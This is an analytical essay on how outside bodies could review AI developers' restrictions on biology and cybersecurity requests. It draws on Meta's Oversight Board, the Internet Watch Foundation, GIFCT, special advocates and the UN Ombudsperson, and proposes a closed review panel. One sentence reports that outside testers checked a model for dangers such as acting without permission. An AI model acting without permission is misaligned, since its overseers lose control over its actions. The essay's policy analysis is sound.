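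In January, Carozza promised in *What We're Working on Next* (2026) to press for safeguards in language models and to work with more companies. The Board then published its test of how ten models handle political speech. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and on 1 October the Board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

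The Board has a financial interest in this argument because AI companies could replace some of the money it may lose from Meta. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look closely at whether the Board's model fits.

### Have AI companies responded?

No AI company has publicly agreed to work with the Board. In July, Engadget reported that no company besides Meta had shown public interest. The Board would also need Meta's cooperation. Tolomia explains that the Board would have to change its governing legal documents before it could work with AI companies, and Meta had not moved ahead with the changes.

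Social media companies had already turned the Board down. Yoshino suggested in the podcast that they did so because they saw it as Meta's creation, worried about confidentiality, didn't want to give a competitor the credit, and could read its published opinions for free. Companies could also read an AI board's work without joining if all of it were public. If part of its reasoning on biology had to stay confidential, companies would have more reason to join, because only members could read that part.

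Yoshino would prefer a board that many companies fund from the start, but he doubts competitors would join one a single company had already built. He expects AI companies to act only after a large crisis, as Facebook did. In a column called *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects that Meta's experiments in self-governance seemed designed to keep the government away. Yoshino says he has seen no evidence that the Board slowed any regulation, and the EU passed the Digital Services Act while the Board was operating. But this doesn't rule out Khan's suspicion, because nobody can observe what US lawmakers would have done without the Board.

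AI companies have asked for other kinds of oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories, according to an Axios column reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers in the United States. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of several other AI companies praised the idea.

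These proposals are mainly meant to prevent a developer from releasing something too dangerous. An auditor with that job has little reason to notice that a classifier is blocking too many virologists. But FINRA also runs an arbitration service for investors in disputes with their brokers, so an AI version could in principle hear complaints from blocked users too.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

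Anthropic already has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees choose some of the company's directors, and Yoshino and Lemos report that those directors now form a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance its mission against profit.

On paper, the Trust has far more power than Meta's Oversight Board, which can order Meta to restore a photograph but has no say in who runs the company. Yet the Trust can do little for a blocked user. It doesn't hear appeals or publish rulings on particular requests, and replacing a director is not a sensible way to correct a classifier. Klonick distinguishes the Oversight Board, which deals with users' rights, from the Trust, which is concerned with humanity's safety. A trustee could care about over-blocking because it delays medical research, but an individual researcher has no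 right to an answer from the trustee.

The Trust is also harder to examine. Yoshino and Lemos complain that its governing agreement isn't public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override them. Yoshino contrasts the unpublished agreement with the Oversight Board's public charter. One-year terms could make trustees who want to stay cautious about opposing the company, especially without published reasons to show outsiders whether they had gone along with it.

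Formal power over a company can also fail when someone uses it. In the podcast, Klonick recalled that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. He returned within days after a staff revolt, and most of the board members who had removed him left. Meta's Oversight Board has asked for much smaller concessions, which may be one reason Meta has kept obeying its rulings.

A developer could have both an ethics board and a body that hears appeals from blocked users. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* examines how a company could set up such a board to reduce the risks from AI. A board with only that purpose would have no reason to object to an unnecessary block. A body that heard only from blocked users might have the opposite bias, because the people a restriction protects don't know who they are and won't file a complaint.

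### Would a board avoid the hardest question?

Douek credits Meta's Oversight Board with real independence, useful reforms and a better public understanding of how Meta works, but she criticizes it for often avoiding the difficult questions it was created to answer. For example, it cites human rights law but, in her view, applies it shallowly and doesn't explain what theory of free speech should govern a private platform.

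In its ruling on Donald Trump, for example, the Board returned a hard question to the company. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's decision to suspend him after the attack on the US Capitol but criticised the company for making the suspension indefinite. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty rather than choosing one itself. There was a decent argument for this, since a company should write its own penalties before a reviewer applies them, but it left the most controversial part of the case to Facebook.

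In biology, the hardest question is how much useful science a developer should block to prevent a small chance of catastrophe. An AI board could easily spend years avoiding that question by recommending clearer notices, faster appeals and better translations. These changes would be worthwhile, but the developer could adopt 75% of them without changing what it blocks. A duty to act, as Yoshino and Lemos propose, would help only if the board also had to decide the substance of the rule.

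Douek blames this partly on incentives. People reward an institution that looks legitimate, so the Board gains more from careful procedure and polite disagreement than from a ruling that infuriates half its audience. One experiment directly tested the separate question of whether users regard an expert panel as legitimate.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier research had suggested that people would prefer juries because they are both independent and democratic.

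But whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who made it. This fits an earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and her coauthors, in which no appeal design made people see moderation as fairer. A developer whose panel upholds nearly every block should therefore not expect blocked researchers to be much happier.

The result may not fully apply to hazard restrictions. A Facebook user can look at a post and decide whether she agrees with its removal, but a virologist often can't see the evidence behind a block, so she may have to rely more on who made the decision. If so, a panel could win her trust whether or not it was doing a good job. Douek has this worry about using legitimacy to measure success.

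### The human rights test

The Board takes its test for restrictions on expression from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. A restriction must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. The treaty binds governments, but the UN also expects companies to respect human rights. Meta agreed to let the Board judge it by this standard.

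Suppose a virologist asks Opus 5.5 why a weakened virus for a vaccine grows poorly in her cell cultures. A classifier flags the question, and Opus 5 answers instead, less well than Opus 5.5 would have.

Article 19 protects the right to seek and receive information, so the test may apply even though Anthropic hasn't stopped the virologist from saying anything. The Board relied on this right in a case about a news report on the Taliban, where it considered the rights of readers as well as those of the person who posted it. The virologist's case is weaker than theirs, because Meta removed something a newspaper had already written, while she wants a company's model to write something new. It is far from obvious that human rights law entitles her to that. Carozza and Nossel assert that the approach carries over to language models but don't address this difference. A developer could avoid the legal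 argument by agreeing to the test voluntarily, as Meta did.

The table separates the parts of her case that people could argue in public from those that need restricted evidence or technical expertise.

| Step | Arguable in public | Needs restricted evidence or expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | Did the published rule warn her that virology questions might go to a weaker model? | Do the classifier's unpublished instructions match the published rule? |
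| Legitimate aim | Is preventing mass harm a proper reason to restrict answers? | Do internal records show another motive? |
| Necessity | Could she have applied for verified access instead? | How much more would Opus 5.5 help an attacker than Opus 5? |
| Proportionality | What did the worse answer cost her, and do other researchers bear similar costs? | How likely and how serious is the harm that the rule prevents? |

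Anthropic has named virology as a restricted subject and tells users when the model switches, so a user who argued that the rule is unclear would probably lose. A reviewer should still check the private instructions. In a 2025 case about hate symbols, the Board found that Meta's internal criteria were much broader than its public explanation, and it asked Meta to publish the full definition. A hazard board couldn't always ask for that, because the full definition might name dangerous laboratory steps. It could instead read both versions and certify that the public one lists every restricted subject.

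**Legitimate aim.** Preventing a pandemic easily qualifies, since the treaty lists public health and national security among the permitted aims. Fable 5's restriction on AI research would be harder to defend, because critics could argue that Anthropic had a commercial motive to slow its competitors as well as a safety motive. A board would need internal documents to decide which motive mattered more, and even Anthropic might not know.

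**Necessity.** The restriction protects people only if Opus 5 is less useful to an attacker than Opus 5.5. If both models would answer the virologist's question equally well, the block achieves nothing, though she also loses very little. If Opus 5.5 would answer it much better, the block might be necessary, but she loses more. So Anthropic can't consistently argue that Opus 5 is almost as good for her and that falling back to it greatly reduces the danger, unless the two models differ mainly in skills that an attacker needs and she doesn't.

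Settling this would require specialists to compare the two answers in private. Most members of Meta's Board are experts on speech and human rights. With help from people who know the country, they could judge whether a slogan is a threat, but they lack the expertise to tell which of two cell culture protocols would be more useful for making a weapon.

Necessity also requires that no less restrictive measure would work as well. The virologist can argue in public that one would, and this may be her best point. Anthropic already gives vetted scientists lighter restrictions, but only by invitation. If she has no way to apply, Anthropic can't easily claim that blocking her was the least restrictive option. Its reasons for starting with a small pilot would be more convincing if it published a date for opening applications.

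**Proportionality.** The researcher can describe the weeks she lost, and a society of virologists could collect similar accounts from its members. Anthropic can point out that a weaker model answered her instead of refusing, and that she can still ask colleagues or use another service. The evidence of danger comes from capability tests and threat assessments that Anthropic may have to keep secret. A panel that saw all of it might still disagree about the chance of an extreme disaster, which decided the earlier calculation. The panel would also have to decide how much risk strangers should bear for her research. That is a question about values, so it should be debated publicly even if the evidence stays secret.

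### What would a ruling change?

A ruling in the virologist's favor would be harder to apply to other people than a Facebook ruling about a photograph. The Facebook ruling can help others who post the same photograph in a similar context, but the next person who sends the virologist's question might be an attacker. If the panel relied on her university position and her vaccine project, it would in effect have granted her a personal exemption.

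The ruling might also come too late. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after launch, so a board that took several months to decide an early complaint would have ruled on a classifier no longer in use. The board could decide urgent cases faster, but it would then have less time to test the models and consult specialists.

Recommending a change to the rule avoids both problems. The board could invite virologists to comment on the published restriction, examine the sensitive evidence privately and recommend a change that applies to everyone. Meta's experience suggests that such recommendations would also do more good than binding rulings, although Anthropic could reject them. Letting scientists apply for the life sciences programme, for example, would help many more people than correcting a single answer, and Anthropic could respond to that recommendation publicly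 without revealing anything about how the classifier works.

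## Who can check a decision whose evidence must stay secret?

A panel that recommended a change to Anthropic's virology rule would rely partly on evidence that virologists couldn't see, such as tests of how much a model helps an attacker. Child-protection bodies, courts and the United Nations already review decisions involving evidence that must stay secret, such as illegal images or intelligence.

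### A blocklist of illegal images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that the internet industry set up in 1996, looks for images of child sexual abuse online. When its analysts find one on a British website, they tell the hosting company to take it down. If the site is abroad, they add the page's address to a list that internet providers use to block it. According to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, the IWF assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed 311,610.

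Possessing these images is a crime in Britain, so a newspaper can't print a disputed one for readers to judge. The IWF can't publish the list either, because people who want the images could use it to find them. An AI developer has a similar reason to withhold a list of dangerous laboratory steps.

IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* still allows outsiders to appeal, including an ordinary internet user who believes a block is keeping them from legal content. Under IWF's *Content assessment appeal process*, a manager who had no part in the original decision reassesses the page. If the manager still thinks the material may be criminal, the police assess it, and if they agree, the user can take the appeal to an independent inspector. Every reviewer sees the image without the user having to see it.

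But users can appeal only if they know about the block. Open Rights Group's *Internet Watch Foundation*, a page by a British digital rights organisation, explains that the IWF recommends a warning page with a link to the appeals process but doesn't require one. Without one, customers may see no sign that the IWF was involved. Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* complains that the IWF doesn't publish its appeal findings, and asks it to publish the number of appeals, the results and the reasoning.

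The IWF also invites outsiders to inspect its work. The *Internet Watch Foundation Inspection Report 2022* (2022) describes a two-day visit by a retired High Court judge, a cybersecurity specialist, a clinical psychologist and a police expert on abuse images. They sat with the analysts, checked the staff manuals and sampled past decisions. They found that the IWF's own quality checkers intervened in 8% to 10% of decisions, mostly over technical errors. The inspectors published their general conclusions and gave the IWF more detailed reports in private.

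The inspectors could examine material that the public isn't allowed to see, and the judge had no reason to protect the analysts. But the IWF's Board had requested the inspection, and it lasted only two days, though the IWF had confirmed about 252,000 reports the year before. The published report doesn't include the number of decisions the team sampled or the number it disagreed with, so readers can't work out an error rate.

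The complaint figures don't show how accurate the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF's) assessments are. When an inspector read all the complaints about them, the IWF had upheld none, and the inspector found those outcomes reasonable. Nobody had ever appealed against a takedown notice. Very accurate assessments would produce these figures, but so would hosting companies deleting whatever the IWF names because they don't want to defend it.

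### Four days in December 2008

The IWF's best-known mistake involved a page that millions of people could judge for themselves. On 4 December 2008 somebody reported a Wikipedia article about the German rock band Scorpions' 1976 album, whose cover showed a naked child. The next day the IWF added the article and the page describing the image to its list. It rated the picture at the lowest of five levels of severity.

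The block had unintended effects. Several large internet providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering machines, so Wikipedia could no longer tell those customers apart. Because Wikipedia bans vandals by their internet address, it had to stop anonymous editing from those providers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, complained in a press statement circulated by Walsh (2008) that the block had disenfranchised tens of thousands of editors. The block had also cut off the article's text, while readers could still reach the picture directly.

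*IWF Annual Report* (2009), a blog post by the legal scholar TJ McIntyre, reproduces the IWF's account of Wikipedia's appeal. The IWF reviewed the image with police officers, who confirmed that it was potentially illegal. The IWF won on the narrow question of whether the analyst had applied the law correctly.

The IWF's Board then met to consider the context. On 9 December it removed the page from the list because the image had existed for a long time and was widely available, according to the statement in ITPro's *IWF does u-turn on Wikipedia 'porn' blacklist* (2008). The Board also accepted that the block had defeated its purpose, because the publicity had led more people to the picture.

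Wikipedia's appeal succeeded because the Board could consider whether the block was justified even if the analyst had classified the image correctly. An appeal limited to misclassification would have left the page blocked. A closed review of a hazard restriction also needs the authority to decide whether the restriction is justified, even when the material was classified correctly.

Publicity also helped. Anyone could find out which article was missing, and the album was on sale in shops. The owner of an obscure website might have waited much longer than four days, or never discovered the block. The IWF now has a procedure for risky listings that doesn't depend on press coverage. Under its *URL List Policies Procedures and Processes*, a small Board committee can decide such cases. The committee should meet within three working days and have two independent members for every industry member.

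### Fingerprints of terrorist videos

Reviewers at the IWF can look at the disputed image. Checking a decision is harder with the database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Its members share hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of terrorist images, videos and documents, and nobody can rebuild the original from its hash. GIFCT explains that some hashes match only an identical file, while others also match similar-looking ones.

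When a member company finds a terrorist video, it can add its hash to the database. Another member can then recognise a copy on its own service and decide under its own rules whether to remove it. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the database at about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items. The killing of a man in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for almost 120,000 of those hashes, because people kept uploading altered versions of the attackers' video.

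Critics worry that one company's mistake could spread to many others. Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels", since users face the combined decision of several companies and may not know which one to challenge. Hashes also leave out context. A news report and a propaganda channel can use the same footage, and Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding Hash List Sizes* notes that context often determines whether terrorist material breaks a law or a platform's rules.

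Such a mistake can persist even after successful appeals. In 2022 the Oversight Board described a case in which Meta had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, which its image-matching system used to remove posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank and the system kept removing it until the case reached the Board.

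GIFCT lets members comment on each other's hashes, and most of the comments agree with the original label. But only about 2% of hashes have any comment, so about 2.35 million have no recorded second opinion. The share was also about 2% a year earlier, according to GIFCT (2025). Members may well comment more often on clear cases than on doubtful ones, or the reverse, so their agreement is weak evidence that the other labels are correct.

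Outside researchers at START, a terrorism research centre, led a review of the system's inclusion rules with member companies and six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out the review's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. Such a review is useful, but it can't show how many hashes break the rules. To find that out, someone would have to compare a random sample of hashes with the original files.

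The original files behind the hashes may no longer exist. Privacy laws limit how long companies can keep removed material, and GIFCT lists the loss of the original as one reason members withdraw a hash. Once the file is gone, even a reviewer with full access to the database can't tell whether the hash was right. An AI developer that deletes a disputed request before anyone reviews it would create the same problem.

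### Lawyers who can't talk to their client

Courts have dealt with secret evidence mainly in national security cases. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights found that British courts could not properly review the detention of a man the government wanted to deport as a security threat. Britain responded in 1997 by creating a special immigration tribunal that could examine secret evidence, and a new role for lawyers called special advocates.

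A special advocate is a barrister with security clearance who represents the interests of the person shut out of the secret part of the case. The advocate first reads the open evidence and talks to that person, then reads the secret file. From then on, the two generally can't discuss the case without the tribunal's permission. In the closed hearing, the advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and argues that more of the file should be open.

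The ban on discussion is the main weakness. Suppose the file contains a claim that a suspect met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 3 March. The suspect might have hospital records that prove he was elsewhere, but the advocate can't ask him about that date. The British judge Lord Kerr wrote in 2011, "Evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." That year many special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair, although the system depended on their work. They also found it hard to call expert witnesses, which would be a serious problem in a dispute about virology.

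The European Court set a minimum standard in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects Britain had detained without trial. It accepted that special advocates could help make up for secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

The judgment shows how much disclosure is enough. Some detainees knew that the government accused them of buying particular equipment or meeting named suspects at stated times and places. They could answer these claims without seeing the underlying intelligence, and the Court found no violation in their cases. The Court ruled in favor of four others on this point. Two of them knew the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret. The other two faced little more than a general claim that they belonged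 to extremist groups.

Governments usually object that even a summary can expose an informant, so they may have to choose between exposing the source and dropping the case. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges who had to apply the ruling in Britain later in 2009, thought it was wrong and feared it would destroy the country's system of controls on terrorism suspects. Defence lawyers object that a summary can meet the standard and still leave out the detail that would have cleared their client.

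A blocked AI user would not automatically be entitled to the same protection. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer challenged the loss of his security clearance. The UK Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a summary of the secret evidence, since his liberty was not at stake. Losing access to an AI model is closer to losing a clearance than to detention, so the case for giving users a summary rests mainly on accuracy. The pharmacologist may know something that shows the developer has made a mistake.

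### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and organisations it links to ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida. Countries must freeze the assets of everyone on the list and stop listed people from travelling. GIFCT's database originally covered only material from groups on this list. For years, no independent body heard objections from listed people, and in 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU could not enforce such sanctions without protecting basic rights. The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson the following year.

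The Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments, then about two months questioning the listed person and writing a report. The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is enough information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. The report goes to the 15-member Security Council committee in charge of the list.

Since 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing has come off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The Ombudsperson can't order anything, but a government that dislikes a recommendation has to act against it in front of the other members.

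By 2024, 102 requests had gone all the way through this process, and 71 of them (about 70%) had succeeded (United Nations, 2024). Those 71 led to the removal of 66 people and 28 organisations, since one request can cover several names.

This success rate is much higher than the 3% to 11% for ban appeals at Anthropic, but it doesn't mean 70% of the list was wrong. As with platform appeals, people with strong cases are more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson also looks at whether a listing is justified now, so someone who has left a terrorist group may succeed even if the original listing was right. Still, the rate is good evidence that a reviewer can work with secret information and regularly disagree with the governments that supplied it.

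The Ombudsperson can't force a government to hand over intelligence, and the person on the list can't see everything the government does hand over. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled that the improved procedure still didn't provide effective judicial protection. The post isn't permanent, and Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* gives June 2027 as the end of the current mandate. The process is slow, with about seven cases completed a year, and people on most other UN sanctions lists can't use it.

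### A closed review of a hazard restriction

Suppose Anthropic admits the pharmacologist's company to its biology programme, then withdraws her access because her questions resemble a pattern from one of its investigations. It won't describe the pattern, since attackers could avoid it. An ordinary appeal would probably fail, because she doesn't know what to answer. A closed review could work as follows:

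1. **Preserving the evidence.** She appeals to Anthropic first. If it refuses because of evidence it won't show her, she can ask for a closed review, and Anthropic must keep the relevant records until the review ends, even if that takes longer than the 30 days it planned for Fable 5.
2. **Choosing the panel.** Three people sit: a lawyer with judicial experience, a scientist from the relevant field and a specialist in weapons or cyber threats. A body that no single developer controls appoints them for fixed terms.
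3. **Representing the user.** A second scientist acts as her advocate. The advocate talks to her before reading the file and argues her side in private.
4. **Reading the file.** The panel and the advocate see her requests, the classifier's record, the unpublished rule, the investigation's pattern and any relevant capability tests. They read everything in a secure room and take no copies. They generate the answer that the model withheld only if they can't decide the case without it.
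5. **Telling the user.** She gets a written summary that is specific enough to answer. After reading the file, the advocate can send her more questions, once the panel has checked that they reveal nothing dangerous.
6. **Deciding.** The panel can restore her access, uphold the decision or recommend a change to the rule. It decides within ten working days, or three if a delay could harm patients.
7. **Overruling.** The decision takes effect after five working days unless a named senior executive overrules it and gives the panel written reasons.
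8. **Publishing.** The panel publishes the subject, the kind of challenge, the outcome, and as much of its reasoning as is safe. It also reports how often the company has overruled it. The full reasons go into a secure archive for later inspectors.

The summary matters most. If the pharmacologist were told "Your account sent questions about toxin binding from two countries between 3 and 14 May", she could reply that she was at a conference at the time while a colleague used the account in the office. "We detected suspicious activity" would be as useless to her as a general claim of extremism was to the detainees. An attacker would learn little from the specific summary, because he already knows what he sent and that he has lost access.

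Sometimes even a short summary of the evidence would be dangerous. A government that can't give a detainee enough information may have to release him, but releasing dangerous knowledge because a developer kept its evidence secret would endanger the public rather than penalize the developer. The panel should leave the restriction in place and record the case as "not fairly tested". The developer should publish how many cases end this way, because a large share, such as half, would show readers that the review did little to check its decisions.

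An executive's power to overrule the panel also seems hard to avoid, since the developer may be legally responsible for what its model releases. The UN process suggests making that power awkward to use. The panel's decision should take effect unless the company overrules it, and the company should have to publish how many times it does so.

### How many reviewers should have to agree?

The earlier invented appeals example shows why the voting rule matters. The developer's own reviewer refused about 200 of roughly 2,000 harmless appeals and about 43 of 48 harmful ones. If everyone refused then goes to closed review, about 18% of the panel's cases are harmful, compared with 0.05% of the original blocks, because the first appeal has already released most of the harmless requests.

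Suppose each panel member would release 90% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who must agree to a release | Harmless requests released, of 200 | Harmful requests released, of 43 | Harmful share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 180 | about 4 | 1 in 43 |
| Two of three | 194 | about 1 | 1 in 160 |
| All three | 146 | 0.04 | 1 in 3,400 |

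A majority vote is best for honest users, but it releases a much more dangerous mix of requests than picking blocked requests at random, where about 1 in 2,100 was harmful. A unanimous vote releases a safer mix than random picking but turns away 54 honest users. A majority vote is probably good enough for most cybersecurity requests. For the most dangerous biology requests, all three should have to agree, because nobody can take back an answer once it is given.

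Real panel members read the same file and could all be fooled by the same forged university letter, so the unanimous figure is too optimistic. Before the panel sees a document, someone should check it with the institution that supposedly issued it.

### Where the design could fail

Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. If every person with access has an independent 1% chance each year of leaking something or losing it to a hacker, five readers create about a 5% chance of at least one leak a year, and 50 readers about 40%. Panel members should see only the files for their own cases and read them where the developer already keeps them. The IWF's inspectors also read files on site, because most of the images can't legally leave the building.

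Published rulings can leak information too. An attacker could file several nearly identical cases and compare the outcomes. The panel should join related cases and publish its results in batches, combining subjects that have few cases.

Capture of the panel by the developer would be harder to notice than a leak. The developer chooses which tests to run and writes the first account of the danger, so panel members may gradually come to see each case as the developer's staff do. They may also want consulting work from the company later. Paying the panel from a fund shared by several developers would help, as would banning such work for a few years. The panel should also review a random sample of blocks that nobody appealed, because a developer could otherwise settle its embarrassing mistakes quietly and send only its strongest cases to review.

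Delay could make the procedure pointless. Taking six months is tolerable for a sanctions listing that may last for decades, but a developer might have replaced the disputed classifier by then. A deadline of ten working days is ambitious for a panel that has to read technical evidence, and the panel could meet it only by hearing few cases. Ordinary false positives like the recruiter's résumés, which involve no secret evidence, should therefore never reach the panel.

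National security clearance is the hardest problem. Governments normally give it only to their own citizens, and about 96% of the world's population is not American. If every reviewer of an American developer's rules needed US clearance, a virologist in Nairobi who is subject to those rules could not help judge them.

Reviewers wouldn't need government clearance to read most of the file, because the requests, the classifier's instructions and the capability tests belong to the developer. The developer could vet people from any country and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. US export rules might still prevent foreign reviewers from seeing some technical details, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it.

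Some evidence may come from governments, which already help Anthropic review applications for its highest level of cybersecurity access. The developer could put that evidence in a separate annex that only a cleared panel member reads. The other members would have to trust their colleague's description of it, so a block that depends mainly on the annex should not count as fairly tested.

### What outsiders can check by late 2026

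AI developers have begun to let outsiders see more secret evidence, mainly about whether their models are too dangerous. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a two-day inspection would miss, but might also grow close to the staff.

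Outside review of biological risk has been patchy. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, commented on one of Anthropic's risk reports and described how a reviewer could see the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside testers a nearly final version to assess dangers such as the model acting without permission, but it disclosed no similar outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

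A group of researchers who read the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably hadn't reached the company's next threshold for those weapons. But they noted that the conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three experts had commented on chemical weapons. They couldn't check the unpublished results. A closed panel would face the same shortage of experts and might hire people who had already advised the developer.

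Anthropic's and OpenAI's published procedures give outsiders no role in reviewing individual blocks. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT requires members to be able to handle user appeals, but it doesn't require that anyone outside the company hear them.

Embedded evaluators could start without waiting for a full panel. Each quarter, one of them could check 300 randomly chosen blocked biology requests against the published rule. At five minutes each, this would take about 25 hours. If the evaluator found no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below 1%, and the company could publish that result without revealing any requests.

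## Would fair procedure make a developer's worldwide rule legitimate?

Suppose Anthropic adopts every procedure described so far. It publishes its rule on molecular design, tells the pharmacologist why it blocked her, and lets an independent panel hear her case. The panel rules against her, and she agrees that it treated her fairly. She could still ask why one American company should decide what researchers worldwide can get from its models.

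"Legitimate" has two senses here. Sociologists call a rule legitimate if the people subject to it mostly accept it as rightful. Political philosophers ask whether the company had the right to make the rule, whatever people believe. A rule can be legitimate in either sense without being legitimate in the other. For example, users might accept a rule that the company had no right to make.

### Do people accept decisions made fairly?

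The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known researcher on procedural justice, the theory that people judge authorities largely by how they reach decisions. It holds that people accept even an unwelcome decision more readily if they could give their side, the decision-maker was neutral and respectful, and someone explained the result clearly. A driver who loses in traffic court after a fair hearing may therefore respect the law more than a driver let off by a rude officer.

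With Facebook's permission, Tyler and colleagues tested the theory in two studies of users whose posts the company had removed for breaking its rules. In both, users who thought the procedure had been fair were less likely to break the rules again. In the second, the researchers also sent a randomly chosen group a message emphasising the fairness of Facebook's procedures. Those users were less likely to post new violating content than users who received no message.

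The link between users' ratings and their later behaviour is weak evidence of cause and effect by itself, because an easy-going person may both rate the procedure as fair and stay out of trouble. Randomly assigning the message gives better evidence, but the researchers varied what users heard about the procedure, not the procedure itself. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same reassuring message would work less well if a company sent it about an unfair system. In the earlier experiment that compared actual appeal designs, none of the designs made moderation seem fairer.

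Facebook's measure of success is also a poor fit for hazard restrictions. The pharmacologist broke no rule, and it would be a loss if a courteous message persuaded her to stop asking about venom. A polite notice is also unlikely to stop someone planning an attack. The research, moreover, concentrates on people a platform has acted against. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,487 Twitter users, all of whom had broken the platform's rules. Such surveys can't show whether the people a rule protects would accept it.

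People can also come to accept rules that don't deserve it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes a survey in China in which respondents saw policies with a legal form as more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form. Unless the legal form made the censorship rightful, public acceptance isn't enough to give a ruler the right to rule.

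### Should private rulers follow the rule of law?

Supporters of digital constitutionalism argue that a company that sets rules for millions of people should accept limits like those on a government. In *Digital constitutionalism*, Suzor (2016) proposed judging platforms by the values of the rule of law, the principle that people in power must follow known rules instead of acting on a whim. By this standard, users should genuinely consent to the rules, which should be clear and relatively stable. The company should apply them equally, enforce them fairly and respect human rights.

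Suzor then checked the terms of service of 15 of the largest English-language social media platforms. All 15 gave the platform's owner broad discretion, and most let the owner close an account for any reason or none. Only about half promised to tell users when the terms changed. Because the law treats such terms as an ordinary contract, a user who disliked them could do little except leave. Anthropic's power to withdraw cybersecurity access "in our sole discretion" would fail this test too.

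Consent is the hardest of these standards to meet. In 2009 Facebook promised to obey a user vote on changes to its terms if more than 30% of active users took part. In 2012, 88% of voters opposed a set of changes, but only 668,872 people voted, about 1 in 1,500 of the more than one billion registered users. Facebook made the changes anyway and withdrew its promise of binding votes. A vote on the boundary of a biology classifier would probably attract even fewer people, and most of them couldn't see the evidence of danger.

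The main objection to digital constitutionalism is that good procedure can excuse power that nobody granted. Abiri argues that appeals and court-like boards can justify how a platform uses its power, but not why the platform should have it. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who similarly argued that even corporations with fair procedures don't get their authority from the consent of the people they govern. Douek compares Meta's Oversight Board to a court that makes an authoritarian government more respectable by correcting some of its abuses. An AI developer with an excellent appeals panel might likewise find it easier to argue against a law that would take away its power to decide.

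The objection is right about authority, but it's a poor reason to omit the procedures. The pharmacologist is better off with an appeal than without one, even if nobody authorised Anthropic to block her. Douek also acknowledges that the Board hasn't convinced lawmakers that they can leave Meta alone. Suzor doesn't claim that a company earns unlimited authority by meeting the standards. *Lawless*, Suzor's later book, describes legitimacy as something "we collectively give" to people who exercise power, and the public can give it on conditions or take it back.

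Suzor also accepts that there can be good reasons for decisions to be unaccountable or unpredictable, but argues that real consent matters more when people give up accountability or predictability. With hazard restrictions, a developer has unusually good reasons to keep part of its rule secret, but people can't give informed consent to a rule they can't read. They could at most consent to the procedure for making and checking it.

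### Are appeals aimed at the wrong target?

A developer with a clear right to make rules could still make them badly, and individual appeals might not reveal how. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators wrongly picture content moderation as a series of small court cases. On that view, the obvious remedy is to give each user more rights, such as notices, reasons and appeals. But platforms make far too many decisions for this to work, so Douek thinks it produces "accountability theatre". The most important choices come before any post is written, when a company designs its automated tools and decides which mistakes to accept.

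*Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) suggests asking what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer, since moderation at a large scale will always involve error. Douek gave an example on *The Sunday Show*, a technology policy podcast (Hendrix, 2022). Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks, and in enforcing the ban it also removed volunteers who were making masks. An appeal could help one volunteer, but Facebook would still have to choose between letting more banned advertisements through and removing more volunteers.

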